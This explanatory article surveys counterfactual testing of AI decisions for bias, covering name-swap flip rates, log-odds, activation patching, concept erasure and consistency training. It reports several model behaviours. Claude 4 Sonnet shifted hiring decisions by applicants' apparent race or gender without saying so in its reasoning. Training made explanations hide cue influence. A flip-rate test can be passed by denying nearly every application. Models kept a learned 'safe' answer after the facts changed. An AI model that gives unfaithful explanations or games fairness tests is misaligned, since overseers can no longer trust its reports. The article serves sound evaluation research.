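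An edit of strength 0 leaves the reasoning behind the answer intact, and an edit of strength 3 clearly shifts support to another answer. An edit can change the meaning of a sentence a lot and still be weak. For example, changing "bacon is a meat" to "bacon is a vegetable" matters only if the argument depends on what bacon is. Le and colleagues graded edits with Gemini 3 Flash, and its grades closely matched a human annotator's. They then checked an existing set of edits to models' written reasoning, which other researchers had used to test whether answers depend on it. More than half of these edits had a strength of 0 or 1, so many of the unchanged answers in those tests were not evidence that the explanation was false.

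The researchers tested four small, older models, editing either the question or the model's written reasoning. On one set of science questions, Meta's Llama 3 8B changed 84% of its answers after strong edits to the question, but only 29% after strong edits to its reasoning. At strength 0, the rates were about 15% and 4%. Across the four models, edits to the question that should have made no difference often changed more than 20% of answers.

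In the loan example, this approach would test both the stated reason and the omitted name. Changing the name leaves the argument about debts intact, so it has strength 0. If name swaps flip more verdicts than other edits of strength 0, the name influences the verdicts in a way the explanation omits. Paying off the debts in a denied file is a strong edit, because it removes the stated reason. If the model still denies most of those files, and nothing else in them justifies a denial, the explanation probably gave the wrong reason.

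## If the verdict does not change, was the feature ignored?

An unchanged verdict doesn't show that a model ignored the edited feature. The feature may have moved the model's score, but not enough to change the verdict, or something else in the file may have been enough to produce the verdict. Researchers sometimes still conclude that the model ignored the feature. In *BeliefSim*, Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026) had seven language models predict whether a person would believe a claim, then swapped the person's gender, age group, education or living area. A small Mistral model changed its predictions least often, which they took to suggest "limited dependence on demographic cues". That may be right, but the model was also the second least accurate of the seven on the larger of two datasets, so it may have responded weakly to everything in the prompt.

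### Effects too small to change the verdict

If a model approves loans whenever its log-odds of "approve" are above zero, a name that slightly lowers the log-odds in every file changes the verdict only in files that were barely above zero. The name also lowers the log-odds in the other files, but not enough to change the verdict.

The experiment on professors and nurses by Yang and colleagues, which used a dataset named Bias-in-Bios, found an effect of this kind: a shift of about −0.5 in the log-odds of "professor", but only 0.7 percentage points more flips than from paraphrasing. The log-odds varied enormously between biographies, with a standard deviation of about 15 to 20, so few were close to zero. To see roughly how few, suppose the log-odds $S$ follow a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 17.5, and the swap lowers each of them by $\delta = 0.5$.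 The verdict then changes only where $S$ was between 0 and 0.5:

$$\Pr(0<S<\delta)\approx\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}=\frac{0.5}{17.5\times 2.51}\approx 1.1\%$$

About one verdict in 90 flips, although the swap lowers every biography's score. This only roughly matches the measured 0.7 points. Most biographies clearly describe one profession or the other, so real scores probably cluster away from zero. Also, where paraphrasing already flips borderline cases in both directions, the number of flips a small shift adds is only proportional to roughly the square of its size.

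If the standard deviation were 2, the same shift would flip about 10% of verdicts. A flip rate therefore depends on how many cases are close to the cutoff as well as on how much the feature matters. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, decided whether to look for evidence of a safety problem before acting. Changing how that evidence would come to light flipped 3% to 26% of decisions across the full benchmark. But in sets of about 25 cases near the cutoff, a similar change flipped 48% to 80% of decisions, although it added no information about how likely or severe the problem was.

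Comparing the log-odds directly avoids this dependence on borderline cases. If the probability of approval falls from 95% to 85%, the verdict stays the same, but the log-odds shift by about 1.2, more than twice the shift in Bias-in-Bios. Direct comparison also needs fewer cases. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on only 1,724 biographies, the extra flips from the gender swap were no longer statistically significant for the smaller Qwen3-8B, but measures based on its probabilities still detected the effect.

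Some companies don't give outsiders access to these probabilities, but a tester could still vary a relevant fact until the verdict changes. Suppose a model approves James Smith at any income above $50,000 but approves Jamal Washington only above $52,000. The name has the same effect as $2,000 of income, even if only one applicant in 100 earns between those amounts.

### When another reason is enough

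A hypothetical lender rejects anyone who has a low credit score or lives in a listed postcode. Of 100 applicants from listed postcodes, 90 also have low scores. Changing all 100 postcodes to unlisted ones would change the verdict for only ten applicants, a flip rate of 10%, even though the postcode alone was enough to reject all 100.

The Supreme Court's instruction to change one thing at a time describes what lawyers call but-for causation, in which a feature caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test gives an odd answer for the 90 applicants whose postcode and credit score were both problems. Correcting either one alone still leaves them rejected, so neither counts as the cause of the rejection.

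Philosophers face the same difficulty with David Lewis's theory, which analyses causes in terms of what would have happened without them. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) retells a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks shatter it together. This is called overdetermination, because both causes operate and either alone would have been enough. In preemption, only one of them operates. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it breaks the bottle and Billy's rock hits nothing, but the bottle would still have broken without her throw. Lewis concluded that an outcome can have a cause even if it would have happened anyway.

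If the lender's software checks the credit score first and stops when an applicant fails, the postcode plays no part in the 90 rejections. If it checks both and adds up the reasons to reject, the postcode contributes to all 90. Changing only the postcode leaves the rejections in place under either design. Under both, an applicant who spends two years repairing a credit score will still be rejected because of the postcode.

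Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl addressed such cases in *Causes and Explanations*. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) describes the Halpern-Pearl theory as partly a contribution to Lewis's project. The original theory lets an investigator change the suspected cause while holding other facts fixed, sometimes at values they didn't actually have. The investigator can give a low-score applicant a good score, change the postcode, and find that the verdict now depends on the postcode. Halpern's later version, from *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), requires the other facts to keep their actual values. With the score held low, changing the postcode doesn't change the verdict. Only changing both does, so the low score and the postcode together count as the cause.

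*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) summarizes another approach, which counts a feature as a cause if it belongs to some set of facts that was enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without that feature. A listed postcode is enough by itself, so it counts as a cause.

A tester doesn't have to choose between these definitions. To find out whether the rule uses postcodes, the tester can change them in files that give no other ground for rejection. Where several grounds occur together, the tester can change them in combination, but the number of tests rises quickly, because ten possible grounds can be combined in 1,023 ways.

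### When another detail carries the same information

In the lender's rule, the credit score and the postcode are separate reasons for rejection. A verdict can also stay the same because another detail gives the model the same information as the edited one. Suppose a résumé has the name Jamal Washington and mentions Morehouse College, where most students are Black. Changing the name to James Smith leaves the mention of Morehouse in place. If the model infers race from either detail alone, its verdict may stay the same however much weight it gives to race.

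The table gives invented interview rates for a model that favours applicants whenever it infers that they are Black:

| | Georgetown | Morehouse |
|---|---|---|
| James Smith | 60% | 70% |
| Jamal Washington | 70% | 70% |

A tester who used only the Morehouse résumés would find no effect of the name. Comparing all four versions reveals an effect, although the college may also affect the verdict through its prestige or location.

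Details like these are common in real résumés. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested models on résumés without names or other explicit identifiers. The models could infer ethnicity from the languages an applicant spoke alone, and hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. They also favoured résumés with details associated with Chinese and white men.

Removing the languages as well might not be enough. *Beyond the Name* (2026) kept all language details identical across 620 résumés, but the nine models in the study still identified applicants' sociocultural background from the rest of the prose, with an overall recovery rate of 0.757. This doesn't prove that a model would use that information when choosing whom to interview. However, a low flip rate on name swaps can't rule it out, because the models can often work out an applicant's background without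 the name.

### Can anything change the verdict?

A model may also keep its verdict because it responds to very little in the case. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether an AI judge noticed when an answer went from satisfying a rubric to violating it. They took conversations about health, each with one criterion written by a clinician, and had a small Mistral model write two answers to each, one meant to meet the criterion and one meant to break it. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model then judged each answer separately. These are its verdicts on 493 pairs:

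| The judge accepted | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer meant to meet the criterion | 186 | 37.7% |
| Only the answer meant to break it | 88 | 17.8% |
| Both answers | 107 | 21.7% |
| Neither answer | 112 | 22.7% |

The researchers give the share of unchanged verdicts as 39.6%, but their counts total 219 pairs, or 44.4%. If the judge had tossed a coin for each answer, about 25% of pairs would have landed in each row, so it responded to the content, but only weakly. It accepted 59% of the answers meant to meet the criterion and 40% of those meant to break it.

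A second experiment kept the answer the same and reversed the criterion. With answers from Google's Gemma, the judge kept its verdict in 83.2% of 1,000 cases. In 82.4%, it found that the answer failed both the original criterion and the reversed one, which would rarely be correct if the two were exact opposites.

The judge was a small model from 2024, and some of the failures may come from badly written answers or criteria, although the researchers checked them by hand. Still, if this judge had a flip rate of 2% in a name-swap test, that would be poor evidence that it ignores names, since its verdicts often stayed the same even when the quality of the answer was reversed.

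Newer models respond to relevant changes much more reliably in some settings. In the experiment on safety evidence, the models sometimes chose not to look at the evidence because looking had a downside. Removing that downside changed the decision in 91% to 100% of selected cases, depending on the model, and making the possible harm more severe changed it in 79% to 100%.

Models do less well when a change of circumstances conflicts with a rule they have learned. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, Choi and Kwon (2026) gave 12 models dilemmas with a clear safe choice, then added a fact that made another choice safer. For example, leaving a running process alone may normally be safest, but not if the process is ransomware encrypting the company's files. When the models had chosen correctly at first, they kept the old answer in 32.4% of the safety cases, compared with 15.1% in similar tests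 of common sense. The rate was 22.8% for GPT-5.4 and 43.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Choi and Kwon also had another language model classify the explanations for 121 failures, and checked a sample of the classifications by hand. Every explanation acknowledged the new fact, except some from the smallest model, and most then rejected that kind of action whatever the circumstances. So a verdict can stay the same even when the model has processed the change and written about it. Some of this caution may be sensible, since a message claiming an emergency can be a trick.

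These results are a good reason to test relevant and irrelevant changes on the same files. Suppose a name swap flips 1% of a loan model's verdicts. If doubling the debts in those files flips 70%, the verdicts were easy to change, so the low rate for names is some evidence that names matter little. If doubling the debts flips only 3%, the files may be too far from the cutoff for any ordinary edit to change the verdict, or the model may respond little even to relevant changes. In either case, the 1% rate is almost no evidence of how much names matter.

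Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, provide software that runs both kinds of test on AI judges. In one trial, they edited records of AI agents' work so that each either met or broke the grading criteria. Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 15 of 16 records that met the criteria but 11 of 16 that broke them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized 12 and 14, respectively. With so few records, these gaps could be due to chance, but they suggest how a judge can be steady and still miss violations.

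### Equal decisions with different explanations

Two applicants can also receive the same decision for different reasons. In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2025) looked for this in small neural networks they trained on credit, income and mortgage records. They matched each person with a real person from another demographic group who had similar finances and the same recorded outcome, then compared which features contributed most to each person's score.

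To estimate the contributions, they used a method known as integrated gradients. It moves in small steps from an average applicant to the actual one and adds up how much each feature changes the score along the way. They scaled each person's list of contributions, $g$, to length 1 and compared it with the match's list, $\tilde g$:

$$\Delta=\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert g-\tilde g\rVert$$

A value of 0 means the features contributed in the same proportions, and 1 means their contributions were exactly opposite. On a German credit dataset, an ordinary network gave 68% of applicants the same decision as their match but with different feature contributions. Three methods that aim to make outcomes fairer raised this share to about 90%. On mortgage data from 2024, the share was about half for every standard method.

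These percentages do not measure how many people the networks treated unfairly. Suppose a lender adds up income and savings with the same weights for everyone. One applicant qualifies through a high income and another through large savings, so their contributions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The difference $\Delta$ is 0.71, higher than the average for any method on the German data, even though the lender applied the same rule to both. Matching makes the finances similar, but other features can still differ. Editing only the group in a single person's file would avoid this problem, but it would not change details, such as the postcode, that group membership may have influenced.

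### Copying activity from one file to another

Researchers can also intervene inside a language model, which represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. Activation patching copies some of these numbers from one run of the model into another. For the loan model, it would work like this:

1. Run the file with the name Jamal Washington and save the activation of one component, such as a single neuron.
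2. Run the file with the name James Smith and record the log-odds of approval.
3. Run the James Smith file again, but replace that component's activation with the saved one, and record the new log-odds.

The change from step 2 to step 3 is the component's indirect effect:

$$\text{IE}=y(x_{\text{James}};\,a\leftarrow a_{\text{Jamal}})-y(x_{\text{James}})$$

Here $y$ is the log-odds of approval, $x_{\text{James}}$ is the file, and $a$ is the component's activation. A negative effect means the component passes on information about the name that counts against Jamal Washington, even if the model still approves the loan. Patching can therefore locate an influence that is too weak to flip a verdict.

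Redundancy can also hide a component's influence, as Mueller explains. Two neurons may each be enough to drive a third close to its maximum, so changing either one alone has little effect. Some models also have backup components that take over when researchers disable the usual ones. A search that changes one component at a time can miss all of these. Mueller recommends adding activity where it is normally absent, as well as removing it where it is present, and testing components in groups, though a large model has too many groups to test them all. As of 2024, researchers had found backup components in large language models but had not yet shown true overdetermination, as in the two-neuron example. Mueller also noted that the effects of several components usually add up, which makes each one easier to detect.

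### Hiring bias that a simple test misses

Concept removal is a broader intervention that aims to stop a model from using a concept such as race, wherever the information comes from. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried it on hiring models in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, after finding a bias that simpler tests had missed.

In one study, researchers gave models résumés whose names suggested different races and genders, and told the models not to discriminate. With a short, generic prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was close to zero. The researchers then added Meta's name, a location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With this context, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended Black candidates for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white ones. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew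 from 2 points to 11.

Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that test because the newer model rejected nearly everyone. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

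The near-zero result on the simple prompt has at least two possible explanations. The added details may have created the bias, or the model may have given slightly higher scores to Black candidates all along, and the details may have moved more résumés close to the cutoff. Comparing interview rates can't distinguish these explanations, but measuring the log-odds under both prompts could.

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no case in which a model cited race or gender. They then looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped with the candidate's apparent demographics. Claude did not acknowledge the demographics in its reasoning for any of them. Chance may explain some of those flips, but it is unlikely to explain all of them, since Claude recommended Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points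 more often in that test.

To remove the bias, the researchers averaged the model's activations over prompts about white people and over prompts about Black people. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gave a direction $u$ associated with race. They then changed each activation $v$ as follows:

$$v'=v-\big(\langle v,u\rangle-b\big)\,u$$

The term $\langle v,u\rangle$ measures how far the activation lies along the race direction, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit sets every activation's value along that direction to $b$, so it no longer points toward either group. A second edit did the same for gender, and both were applied at every layer and every word.

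In the four open-weight models the researchers edited, the gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always stayed below 2.5. The edits lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than half a point for two of the models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two. The edits also worked on real résumés, even though the researchers had found the directions using short invented scenarios.

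The race edit also worked on proxies for race. In another test, the résumés had no names but listed membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly white university, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit greatly reduced this preference. Karvonen and Marks treat this as their best evidence that the models were responding to race and not to the colleges' prestige or location. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because a direction learned from race may also carry information about class or education. Removing equally large directions unrelated to race would show how much of the reduction any edit of that size would produce.

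### What internal evidence leaves open

Finding a concept inside a model does not show that the model uses it. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that models can represent people's expertise differently depending on their demographics, even when behavioural tests detect no difference. Strengthening or weakening the representation of expertise changed hiring rates, so that representation can affect decisions. The demographic differences in it may or may not be large enough to affect real decisions, which may depend on how close the candidates are to the cutoff.

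*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) proposes a more direct test for credit decisions. The researchers take the average difference between a model's activations for two demographic groups, add it to the activations for individual applicants at increasing strengths, and count how many decisions flip. If shifting the activations toward one group flips more decisions than shifting them toward the other, the model may have a directional bias that its ordinary decisions don't reveal. But a large enough shift could flip almost any decision, so the result is most relevant to real applicants when the shift is about as large as the change in activations that a name or a college produces.

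It is also hard to know whether an edit has removed a concept. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) compared ways of changing the gender represented in Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. The table shows how accurately the researchers could still recover the original gender after each edit, and how often the model's next word favoured the new gender.

| Edit | Original gender recovered | New gender favoured |
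|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | – |
| The researchers' own method | 63% | 99% |
| MiMiC | 89% | 90% |
| Mean matching | 94% | 81% |
| Activation addition | 99% | 93% |

The three older methods usually changed the model's output, so they would have seemed to work to someone who looked only at the output. But they made the original gender easier to recover. The new method removed more of the original gender, but some remained, and accuracy in recovering a person's profession fell by 6.7 percentage points. This is why we can't conclude from a smaller gap in interview rates that the information is gone. It doesn't show that Karvonen and Marks's edits left race or gender behind, because they used a different model and task.

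Internal edits can also have unwanted effects. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), disabling features linked to bias reduced racial bias for technical jobs but could increase it for manual ones, and an edit to features related to education reduced gender bias but increased racial bias. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) selected neurons by how much their responses differed between groups and, like a flip rate, ignored which group the difference favoured. Switching off more of these neurons could reverse the bias.

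Knowing exactly how a model uses a feature would not tell us whether it should. Removing information about a patient's sex from a medical model's activations could prevent a mistake about a cut finger but cause one about sudden abdominal pain.

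## Can a model be trained or built to pass?

Developers can bring a model's flip rate down to zero without improving its decisions. The simplest way is to build a loan model that denies every application. A model that denies nearly everyone gets much of the same benefit. If it approves a share $p$ of the files under the original names and a share $q$ under the new ones, then

$$\text{flip rate}\le\min(p+q,\;2-p-q)$$

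A model that approves 3% of files under each set of names can't have a flip rate above 6%, even if it never approves the same applicant under both names. A lender could therefore improve its score just by making fewer loans.

Training can also produce constant verdicts by accident. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Google's small Gemma 2 2B to choose a particular answer equally often whether or not the prompt suggested it. A model that always answers D meets that goal. They tried seven learning rates, which set the size of each training step. At five of them, the model ended up giving one letter, or no readable answer, at least 95% of the time. They discarded these versions, but even the one they kept answered D to just over half of the questions. When a wrong suggestion came right after the answer options,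 it seemed to follow the suggestion 54% less often than before training. The reduction was only 18% by a stricter count that allowed for its preference for D.

### Removing the feature before the decision

Blinding means removing a feature before the model sees the case. If software replaces each applicant's name with a number, the James Smith and Jamal Washington files become identical, and only randomness can make the verdicts differ. A name-swap test of this system mainly checks whether the software found every name.

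Removing the name is enough if the name was the only problem. But models can also infer race from details such as a college, so the tester has to change what remains in the file. Blinding can also remove information the decision needs, such as a patient's sex.

### Letting fixed rules decide

Basu and Chakraborty tried a less drastic separation in ICE-GUARD. The language model still reads the whole file, but it no longer makes the decision. For a loan, the process has two steps:

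1. The model fills in a form. It rates the applicant's credit as good, fair or poor, employment as stable or unstable, and debt relative to income as low, medium or high.
2. An ordinary program awards two points for good credit, one for stable employment and one for low debt. It approves the loan if the total is at least two.

The program never receives the name, but the name can still change the verdict, because the model that fills in the form does get it and has to judge whether the applicant's credit is "good". Suppose an applicant has a stable job, medium debts and a few late payments. The model might rate the credit as good when the name is James Smith, which leads to three points and a loan, but only fair when the name is Jamal Washington, which leads to one point and a denial.

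These are the flip rates for some of the nine models that the researchers tested both ways:

| Model | Model decides | Fixed rules decide |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 6.2% |

Seven of the nine models improved. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that GPT-5.2 got worse because it filled in the forms inconsistently. But the increase in its flip rate is uncertain, because 3.7% is only 11 flips in 300 pairs. The rule-based tests generally used more cases than the others, so the two columns aren't based on exactly the same files.

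The results differed by field. In hiring, the rules eliminated flips, including the 10.9% that had followed credential changes. In finance, they roughly halved the flips from authority and framing swaps. But in education, flips rose from 0.0% to 16.3% after framing swaps and from 0.9% to 12.2% after authority swaps. The new process probably created most of these education flips, since they were almost absent when the models decided for themselves, though the researchers describe them as residual bias. The education form includes a subjective rating of how well the applicant fits the program. A slight change in a rating like this can push the total across a fixed cutoff, whereas a model judging the whole application might have given the same verdict.

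Fixed rules are most likely to be a real repair when the form asks for checkable facts. A model could copy the applicant's monthly income and debt payments, and a program could calculate the ratio and compare both figures with the file. The name could then affect those figures only through a copying error. If the form asks for ratings, the tester should compare the completed forms as well as the verdicts. In the lending example, changing a credit rating from fair to poor never changes the verdict, because both earn no points.

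The rules themselves may also be bad. In the Silverline Analytics example, the model rated the company's finances as strong in both versions, and the program recommended buying the shares both times, but a program that recommended buying every share would have passed too. Removing the influence of JP Morgan's analyst also removed any real evidence that the analyst's opinion provided.

### Four ways to train for consistency

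Consistency training changes the model itself. Most research on it concerns cues that developers want the model to ignore, such as "I believe the answer is B". Developers start with pairs of prompts that are identical except for the cue and train the model to respond the same way to both. The four main methods differ in what they match across each pair.

The first method matches the model's words. Its usual name is bias-augmented consistency training. The developer records the original model's response $y$ to the prompt without the cue, then trains the model to write that response when the cue is present. Training minimizes

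$$L_{\text{output}}=-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{cue}})$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{cue}})$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to that response.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced a second method, which matches activations. It minimizes the average squared distance between two sets of internal activations:

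$$L_{\text{activation}}=\operatorname{mean}_{t,\ell}\,\lVert h_{\theta,t,\ell}(x_{\text{cue}})-h_{0,t,\ell}(x_{\text{clean}})\rVert^2$$

Here $h_{\theta,t,\ell}$ is the trained model's activation at token $t$ and layer $\ell$, and $h_0$ is the original model's. The comparison covers only the text after the cue, where the two prompts are the same. The two methods were about equally good at making Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to adopt a wrong answer that a user preferred, but output matching was better at stopping prompts designed to get around the model's safety training.

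*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) introduced attention matching. Language models contain many attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Attention matching trains each head to distribute its attention over the shared text the same way with and without the cue.

The fourth method matches only how often the model gives the suggested answer. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, sample many responses to both prompts and give each response to the cued prompt a reward:

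$$r=-(p_{\text{cue}}-p_{\text{clean}})(T-p_{\text{cue}})$$

The two rates $p$ are the shares of responses that give the suggested answer, and $T$ is 1 if this response gives it and 0 if not. Suppose the rate is 40% with the cue and 5% without it. A response that gives the suggested answer gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.60, or −0.21, and any other response gets +0.14. Training therefore makes the suggested answer less common until the rates are equal. Every response then gets a reward of zero, so a model that always answers D can satisfy this method.

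All four methods take the model's own behaviour as the target, so developers don't need to write the correct answers. But the target may be wrong. In the comparison by Gupta and colleagues, only 45% of the target answers for Gemma and 53% of those for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were correct. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes tests on models that researchers had trained to misbehave. Consistency training suppressed some faults, such as exploiting flaws in a scoring system, but worsened sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users.

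With name swaps, it is also unclear which verdict the model should be trained to give. If it approves James Smith and denies Jamal Washington, a developer can remove the flip by training it to approve both or deny both, and the flip rate doesn't show which is right. Rate matching can instead pull both approval rates toward their average, but the average may also be wrong.

### Fewer flips and less disclosure

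Output matching can make a model's explanations less faithful. The target response comes from a prompt without a cue, so it never mentions one. Training the model to reproduce that response discourages both following the cue and reporting any influence it had.

Imran and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. For questions where adding a cue had changed the model's answer to the one the cue suggested, they counted how often the response mentioned the cue. After output matching, both models mentioned cues much less often, including kinds of cue that were absent from training. After rate matching, neither model mentioned those new kinds significantly less often, though GPT-OSS did mention the trained kind less often.

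Part of the fall could be an artefact, because some answers change by chance, which gives the model no reason to mention the cue. If training removes many of the changes the cue caused, chance accounts for a larger share of those that remain. But this doesn't explain why GPT-OSS mentioned new kinds of cue less often after output matching, which didn't reduce their average influence on its answers. A flip-rate test on those cues would have shown no average improvement, and it would not have detected that the explanations had become less honest.

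### The four methods compared

In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues published the first comparison of all four methods on the same training data. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,213 multiple-choice questions, always placing a suggested answer before the question. They measured how often a wrong suggestion changed an answer the model had got right without it. In the table, "new kinds of cue" covers five others, such as a misleading fact or a set of wrongly answered examples.

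| | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, new kinds of cue | Llama, trained cue | Llama, new kinds of cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 55% | 56% | 42% |
| Output matching | 12% | 42% | 35% | 42% |
| Activation matching | 24% | 48% | 24% | 33% |
| Attention matching | 26% | 49% | 27% | 35% |
| Rate matching | 9% | 28% | 4% | 19% |

Every method worked on the trained cue, but the improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of cue. Some of the improvement also didn't come from matching. When the researchers trained another version of Gemma on the same target answers without any cues in the prompts, its rate of following the trained cue fell by two thirds as much as it did with output matching. The same procedure made Llama follow cues more often.

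The researchers also tested correct suggestions. They took questions the model had answered wrongly by itself and suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. Before activation matching, Llama followed 66% of the correct suggestions and 57% of the wrong ones. Afterwards, it followed 18% of the correct ones and 15% of the wrong ones. With every method, correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones.

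Whether this is a fault depends on how reliable the suggestions are. In the training data, only 239 of the 1,213 suggestions were correct, about the rate expected from random guessing among five options, so ignoring them was sensible. But a doctor's suggested diagnosis is right far more often than chance, so a model that learns to ignore all suggestions will lose useful evidence. Training didn't teach the models to tell correct suggestions from wrong ones, though it didn't destroy an existing ability either, since the original models followed wrong suggestions nearly as often as correct ones.

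Gupta and colleagues tried to teach a model when to follow a suggestion by changing the targets for output matching. In one version, they based the targets on the correct answers. The model then kept more of its willingness to follow correct suggestions but resisted wrong ones less. They point to a more promising experiment by Qian Wang and colleagues, in which suggestions were right half the time and the model earned a reward for correct answers whether the suggestion was right or wrong. Those models kept their performance when the suggestion was right.

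### When the cue moves

Much of the training's effect disappeared when the same cue was moved to another part of the prompt. The table shows how much each method reduced the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions, compared with the original model. Each cell gives the result for Gemma, then Llama, and a negative number means the trained model followed wrong suggestions more often.

| | Before the question, as in training | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
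|---|---|---|---|
| Output matching | 95% / 72% | 40% / −15% | 18% / −21% |
| Activation matching | 92% / 93% | 13% / 10% | 9% / 7% |
| Attention matching | 91% / 92% | 6% / 7% | 3% / 5% |
| Rate matching | 92% / 97% | 54% / 75% | 38% / 62% |

Llama kept most of its improvement after rate matching. Gemma's bias toward D inflates its figures for the same method.

When the researchers compared only early and late cues that the original Llama had followed about equally often, activation matching still removed 82% of the effect of cues placed before the options and 17% of the effect of cues placed after them. The greater initial strength of the later cues therefore doesn't explain the pattern. Giving cues new wording mattered much less than putting them in new positions.

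This may be partly because these models process text in order, so each token can draw only on earlier tokens. When the cue comes first, training can reduce its effect on how the model processes the question and the options. A cue at the end comes after the model has processed them, and it can influence the answer directly.

The researchers also used activation patching on a few attention heads already known to carry cues to the answer, giving them the activations they would have had without the cue. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors caused by cues, depending on the model and the method, while patching random heads corrected at most 12%. So the original route was still there and still carried most of the errors. Most of these errors involved kinds of cue that were absent from training, so the result is weaker evidence about what happened to the trained cue.

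Gupta and colleagues acknowledge several other limits of their study. They tested two small models that answered with only a letter, although output matching and rate matching were designed for models that reason before answering. Each method kept its own training settings, so the rankings may partly reflect those settings. The comparison of correct and wrong suggestions on the same questions was exploratory, and only 14 of the 27 predictions they scored came true.

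### An older warning from code

Research on vulnerability detectors had already shown that such improvements can be narrow. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) tested six detectors, all small language models by today's standards. They used 11 edits that leave a vulnerability in place, such as renaming a function, reordering its parameters or adding a comment. They trained each detector on functions with one kind of edit and tested it on functions with the same edit or a different one.

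The table gives the average change in score compared with a detector trained and tested on unedited functions. The score is accuracy for the first dataset and F1 for the second.

| Training functions | CodeXGLUE | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | −2.5 points | −4.3 points |
| Same edit as in the test | −0.7 points | −0.8 points |
| Different edit from the test | −3.2 points | −5.9 points |

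Training on the edit used in the test recovered about two thirds of the loss, but training on a different edit made the loss larger. This suggests that the detectors had not learned to ignore irrelevant changes in general. Training on a mixture of all the other edits helped somewhat, perhaps because some of the edits were similar, such as different ways of adding comments.

Risse and Böhme also tested whether the detectors responded to a relevant change. They collected pairs from real projects, each made up of a vulnerable function and the same function after programmers had fixed it. Detectors with ordinary training averaged 66% accuracy on the usual test but 43% on these pairs. Guessing at random or giving both functions in every pair the same verdict would have scored 50%.

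### Training a model to know when a difference matters

Demir and colleagues took on a harder goal in October 2026. They wanted a model to give people of different races and genders equally good answers where the difference is irrelevant, but adapt its answers where it matters. A request for cooking instructions should get the same answer whoever asks, but a request for notable female filmmakers should get a list of women. Their dataset labels 1,737 prompt pairs as needing equivalent answers, 379 as needing different ones and 466 as allowing either.

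They began with a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B that they had trained only on conversations that don't refer to people. It treated groups alike but wasn't very helpful. They then used ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a second model, called a reward model, scores the answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The answers became more helpful, but the differences in how the model treated groups grew.

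The reward model was partly responsible. When it scored the same answer under two prompts that differed only in race, it gave the white version the higher score 69% of the time; for gender, it gave the male version the higher score 74% of the time. An answer also scored slightly higher under the prompt it was written for, so training encouraged the model to tailor its answers to each group. A fixed bonus for one group would have no effect on training, because this form of reinforcement learning compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt.

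Their most successful remedy compares the two sets of answers under a single prompt. To compare answers for a woman and a man, the software rewrites the man's answers so that they refer to a woman, then scores both sets under the woman's prompt. The difference in average score is

$$\delta=\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]$$

where $r$ is the reward, $x$ is the woman's prompt, $y$ is an answer to it, and $\tau(y')$ is a rewritten answer from the man's prompt. Training penalizes the square of this difference, and does the same under the man's prompt. An answer can use different words without penalty as long as it scores equally well.

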